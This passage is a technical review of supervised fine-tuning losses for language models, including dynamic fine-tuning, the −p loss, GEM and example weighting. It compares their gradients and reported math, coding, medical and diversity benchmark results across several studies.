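The log loss and −p give almost the same gradient for a likely token, but at a probability of 0.01 the gradient from −p is a hundred times smaller. Suppose a response has 90 tokens with a probability of 0.9 and 10 with a probability of 0.01. The 10 unlikely tokens supply 52 percent of the total gradient on the correct tokens' logits with the log loss, but only about 1 percent with −p.

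The log loss does not distinguish between two situations in which a demonstrated token has a low probability, which Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. The model may be uncertain, in which case the token is useful information. Or it may assign a high probability to another sensible continuation, in which case the demonstration may be noisy and a strong correction can overwrite something the model had right.

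### Dynamic fine-tuning

The best-known alternative comes from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which also treats supervised tuning as reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration. For the two gradients to match, the reward for that copy must be 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the whole response. If *p* is 0.01, the model would write the demonstration about once in 100 attempts and receive a reward of 100 for it, so the average update per attempt equals one ordinary training step on the demonstration.

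Wu, Zhou and colleagues consider the factor 1/p a flaw, because it gives the largest rewards to the responses the model finds least likely. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning or DFT, cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

L = −Σₜ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

The "sg" (stop-gradient) means that the program treats that probability as a constant when it computes the gradient, which gives the gradient of −p. The change takes one line of code.

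However, the derivation applies to whole responses, while the method weights single tokens. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting by the probability of the whole response, as the derivation requires. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 15.8 percent on math, about the same as the untuned model's 15.9, compared with 31.6 when they weighted by token. Token weighting maximizes the expected number of tokens the model would get right if it sampled each one after the correct earlier tokens. It has to be justified by its results, because the comparison with reinforcement learning supports a different loss.

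They tuned five models on 100,000 worked math solutions and averaged the accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Model | Untuned | Log loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT also beat the log loss at each of four learning rates, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the gap. With cleaner solutions written by a stronger model, the log loss did much better, but DFT still led 38.2 to 29.2 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the log loss raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1.

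The tokens that DFT left with very low probabilities were mostly commas and words such as "the" and "let". This fits the idea that many unlikely tokens in a math solution are interchangeable wording.

DFT also sharpens the model's predictions. *PriFT* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which likely tokens get larger updates, which make them more likely, while the probabilities of unlikely tokens stay near zero. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common token in the data. If 60 percent of demonstrations answer the cuckoo question with "The common cuckoo" and 40 percent with "A cowbird", the log loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers in those proportions, while the loss −p is lowest when it always says "The common cuckoo".

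Sharper predictions help on the math tests because Wu, Zhou and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, directly from the model's probabilities. Over hundreds of tokens, a less sharp model is more likely to pick a bad token somewhere. Sampling from the ordinary model at a lower temperature may therefore give some of DFT's gain without a new loss.

### The claim of excessively large gradients

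Wu, Zhou and colleagues say that the factor 1/p makes the gradient "excessively large" when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, and that this makes training unstable. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call the same effect "gradient explosion".

The factor of 1/p doesn't make the gradient explode for a language model's token probabilities. If *p* is one in a million, 1/p is a million, but *p* changes with its logit at a rate of only about one in a million, so the product of the two is just under 1. The gradients on all the other logits add up to the same amount in the opposite direction, and the remaining steps from the logits to the weights contain no factor of 1/p. The loss is 13.8 nats in this case and can grow without limit, but the gradient on the logit can't exceed 1.

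A token with a probability of one in a million therefore gets only about twice the push of a token with a probability of 0.5. The log loss gives unlikely tokens moderately more weight than likely ones, while the loss −p gives them almost no weight. The results with DFT may still be right, but they need an explanation other than exploding gradients.

Gan and colleagues observed unstable training when they removed their limit on unlikely tokens. But their method also lowers the probability of poor responses, which is a different case. Log p can fall without limit, and the downward push stays near full strength even when the token is already very unlikely.

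### Repeating the math results

Gan and colleagues ran DFT and the log loss again on the same source of training data. Their tests include two that the original paper also used:

| Model and test | Original: log loss | Original: DFT | Rerun: log loss | Rerun: DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AMC23 | 18.8% | 38.1% | 31.3% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Minerva Math | 13.0% | 20.9% | 24.0% | 23.8% |
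| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AMC23 | 26.1% | 45.0% | 41.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Minerva Math | 16.7% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 35.3% |

The DFT scores are fairly close in the two studies, but the log loss scored far higher in the rerun. Over all six of Gan and colleagues' math tests, DFT's average lead was about 3 points for both Qwen models and under 1 point for DeepSeekMath. The advantage on math is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how well the log loss performs. Differences in how the two groups tested their models could account for much of the gap between the studies.

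The advantage also depends on how complex the solutions are. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained models on written-out reasoning and found that −p did better when the reasoning was simple and the log loss did better when it was long and complex. This may be because complex reasoning includes moves a base model rarely makes, such as going back to check a step, and −p gives little weight to the words that begin them.

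They also tested the models trained on math reasoning on general knowledge, science and coding. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 23.5 percent with the log loss and 20.0 percent with −p. Qwen3-4B's averages were nearly equal, at 37.3 and 37.8 percent, but −p was 4.6 points worse on coding and 4.7 points better on science. Both losses used the same training settings, which may have suited one better than the other.

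### Strong and weak base models

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, looked for the conditions under which each loss wins, using 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. They estimated how much a base model already knew by the average probability it gave the training tokens. This was about 0.8 for math, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical questions, and at most 0.07 for puzzles with large letters drawn from keyboard characters. The table shows typical results:

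| Task and model | Untuned | Log loss | Loss −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 63.6% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Seven low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1% | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

The −p loss did better than the log loss where the base model was strong. The two were about equal in medicine, and the log loss did better where the model was weak, sometimes by a wide margin.

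In another experiment, Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the log loss but left out every token with a probability below 0.2. On the four math models, this did about as well as −p, and for Qwen2.5-Math 7B it did slightly better, at 38.2 percent. So the exact shape of the new loss matters little. Most of the gain in math comes from not training on low-probability tokens, which in this data seem to be mainly noise.

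A weak model assigns low probability to nearly everything it has to learn. The loss −p gives most weight to the few tokens that already have high probability, whether or not they help. On the letter puzzles, training with this loss lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score for spelling overlap with the correct answers from 45 to 10 out of 100. If the updates had only been too small, the score would have stayed roughly the same.

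Li, Qiu and colleagues also prove that a different loss is better at each end, but only for the first instant of training and in a simplified model. At the weak end, they assume that the model gives every token the same probability.

The pattern is convincing at the extremes, but the domains were tested differently. The math tests sampled answers at temperature 1, which favors sharper models, while the medical and puzzle tests always took the most probable token. Some of the difference between math and medicine could therefore come from the method of testing.

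The experiment closest to ordinary instruction tuning used 140,000 general examples. On AlpacaEval, after correction for length, the model trained with −p beat the one trained with the log loss in 41.0 percent of comparisons at 3 billion weights, 49.6 percent at 7 billion, and 57.5 percent at 14 billion. According to the paper, only model size changed, but the learning rate also fell by a factor of 50 from the smallest model to the largest. A high learning rate may have hurt −p more than the log loss, so size may not explain the whole trend.

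Outside math, two findings have support from more than one group. For coding, both Wu, Zhou and colleagues and Li, Qiu and colleagues found that −p beat the log loss on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, although the lead on the HumanEval benchmark was 12.8 points in one study and 3.1 in the other. Yu and colleagues' coding results favor the log loss, but their models had trained on math. For new knowledge, the first two groups both found the log loss better, one on factual questions and the other on low-resource languages.

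### Instructions the model finds surprising

An unusual instruction calls for a response that would otherwise have a low probability under the model, so a loss that gives less weight to unlikely tokens can give less weight to the tokens that carry out the instruction. In the cuckoo example, the end marker after three words had a probability of 0.25. It supplies 48 percent of the push on the four correct tokens with the log loss and 27 percent with the loss −p.

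The effect can be worse when the instruction matters for only a few examples. In the earlier translation example, 10 percent of requests are for French. With the log loss, the gradient is 0 for the bias (the general preference for French) and −0.09 for *w*, the weight that applies only when the user asks for French.

With −p, each error is multiplied by the probability of the correct answer, which is 0.9 for English and 0.1 for French. The two gradients become:

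- bias: 0.9 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.072
- *w*: 0.1 × (−0.09) = −0.009

A training step now lowers the bias eight times as much as it raises *w*, so French becomes less likely even when the user asks for it. Leaving out tokens with a probability below 0.2 would be no better, since it would remove the first word of every French translation.

This toy model starts out ignoring requests. In a base model that already tends to follow them, −p would strengthen that tendency. The risk with −p is greatest for requests that go against a model's habits, such as those in *Inverse IFEval*. Comparing −p with the log loss on such requests would be more informative than another math benchmark.

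Newer methods try to separate useful unlikely tokens from noise by considering entropy, which is low when the model is confident, as well as probability. They differ in how they weight unlikely tokens when entropy is low. EAFT gives these tokens less weight, as Li, He and colleagues explain, while RankTuner gives them more, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. Probability and entropy both describe only the model's predictions, so they can't show whether the model or the demonstration is right.

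*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) includes a scheme that sorts tokens by role into answer, citation and prose, and balances the loss across the groups. If a 100-token response contains a 3-token answer, the ordinary average gives the answer 3 percent of the weight, while equal weights for the three groups would give it a third. A similar scheme could give more weight to the parts of a response that carry out an instruction, but someone would have to label them.

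### Lost diversity and the GEM loss

With any of these weights, the log loss still has a one-hot target at each position, with a probability of 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) points out that a weight makes imitation of the demonstrated token stronger or weaker but doesn't specify how the model should divide the remaining probability among the other tokens.

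Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the example "I like coffee". Training on this sentence lowers the probability of "tea", just as imitating "The common cuckoo" lowered the probability of "A cowbird". With only one demonstration per prompt, nothing stops this until the demonstrated token has all the probability.

Their alternative, GEM, began as a simple rule. Training takes from only the model's top choice, and it stops once the demonstrated token is the most probable. The final loss is a smoother version:

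L = −log p(y) + Σₐ q(a) log p(a), where q(a) is proportional to p(a)^(1/β)

The sum runs over all tokens *a*. The distribution *q* is a sharpened copy of the model's own predictions, β is between 0 and 1, and the program treats *q* as a constant. The push on the correct logit becomes 1 − q(y). Suppose β is 0.5 and the model is choosing between two tokens. If the correct one has a probability of 0.8, then q(y) is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. The push is 0.06, compared with 0.2 for the log loss, so learning nearly stops while the alternative still has a probability of 0.2. If the correct token has a probability of 0.01, the push is almost 1, so a model trained with GEM, unlike one trained with DFT, still learns from surprising tokens.

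Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM's gradient equals that of the ordinary log loss computed at a lower temperature, with every logit divided by β and the loss multiplied by β. The model then generates text at the normal temperature, where its predictions are less sharp than in training. If training reached its optimum, a model trained with the ordinary log loss and sampled at a higher temperature would behave the same way. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that real tuning stops well before the optimum, so the two can differ, but the ordinary model at a higher temperature is still the natural baseline.

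They tuned six general models with 8 to 14 billion weights on Alpaca and measured how much the responses to the same prompt overlapped. A language model graded quality from 0 to 5. These are the results for OLMo 2 13B:

| Loss | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short requests | Quality, short requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Log loss | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
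| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Tuning with the log loss doubled the overlap on stories and tripled it on short requests. GEM removed most of the increase on stories and more than half on short requests, but slightly reduced quality. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, the opposite of DFT, and it also preserved diversity. TOFU is Klypa and Cherednichenko's combination of GEM and focal loss. The other models showed a similar pattern, except that Qwen3 8B, which had already gone through later stages of training, was no more diverse on stories before tuning than after.

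This is good independent support for GEM's effect on diversity outside math, but GEM's practical benefits are less certain. Li, Chen and colleagues had reported that GEM beat the log loss by 5 points on chat and 8 on code when Llama 3.1 8B could make many attempts. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested three models on three math benchmarks, measuring how often at least one of several attempts at a problem was right. GEM did better than the log loss in four of the nine cases, worse in four and the same in one.

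TOFU did better in all nine, but its average attempt was less accurate in eight. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 81.7 to 88.0 percent, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 60.1 to 46.8 percent. That trade is worthwhile if a program can pick out the correct answer or if reinforcement learning comes next, but not for a user who sees only one response.

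### Weighting whole examples and groups of responses

Other methods from 2026 assign a weight to each whole example. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each training problem twice and multiplies the ordinary loss on the demonstration by 1 minus the model's success rate. The weight is 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one succeeds, and 0 if both do. With only two attempts the weight is rough, so a problem that the model solves half the time gets a weight of 0 in a quarter of cases.

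This favors problems the model can't solve, whereas DFT favors tokens the model already expects. The two aims can be compatible, since even the solution to a hard problem consists largely of predictable tokens. Before tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark. It scored 52.2 after tuning without the weights and 57.4 with them, so the weights mainly kept tuning from lowering the score. They made no difference to the 0.6B model's score. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that made eight attempts per problem, produced higher scores on this benchmark for both models.

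Gan and colleagues use a group of eight responses to each problem: one demonstration, three solutions from a larger model and four attempts by the model itself. Each response's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If five of the eight are correct and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct responses get a weight of 0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. The method also multiplies the update by the token's probability *p* when *p* is below a threshold, whereas DFT does this for all tokens.

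Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 61.8 percent on the six math tests with this method, 58.8 with GRPO, 56.8 with DFT and 53.6 with the log loss. Adding the larger model's solutions to ordinary tuning raised its average only to 55.1, so most of the method's gain doesn't come from the extra demonstrations. For DeepSeekMath, the method beat the log loss by only about 1 point.

Li, He and colleagues keep the loss unchanged and adjust its effects afterward. They tune a model as usual, freeze the change in its weights, and train small gates that can shrink, reverse or enlarge that change for each token. The gates are trained to make the model's predictions more confident. This helps only if the model already favors the right answer, because otherwise the gates strengthen the wrong one. On math, the method beat DFT by 5.0 and 6.1 points for two Qwen2.5-Math models and by 1.9 for Qwen3-4B. For all three models,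 it also had the highest average score on three coding tests.

The evidence for each of these three methods comes from its own developers. The first two also need a way to score answers, which is available for math problems but usually not for essay requests.
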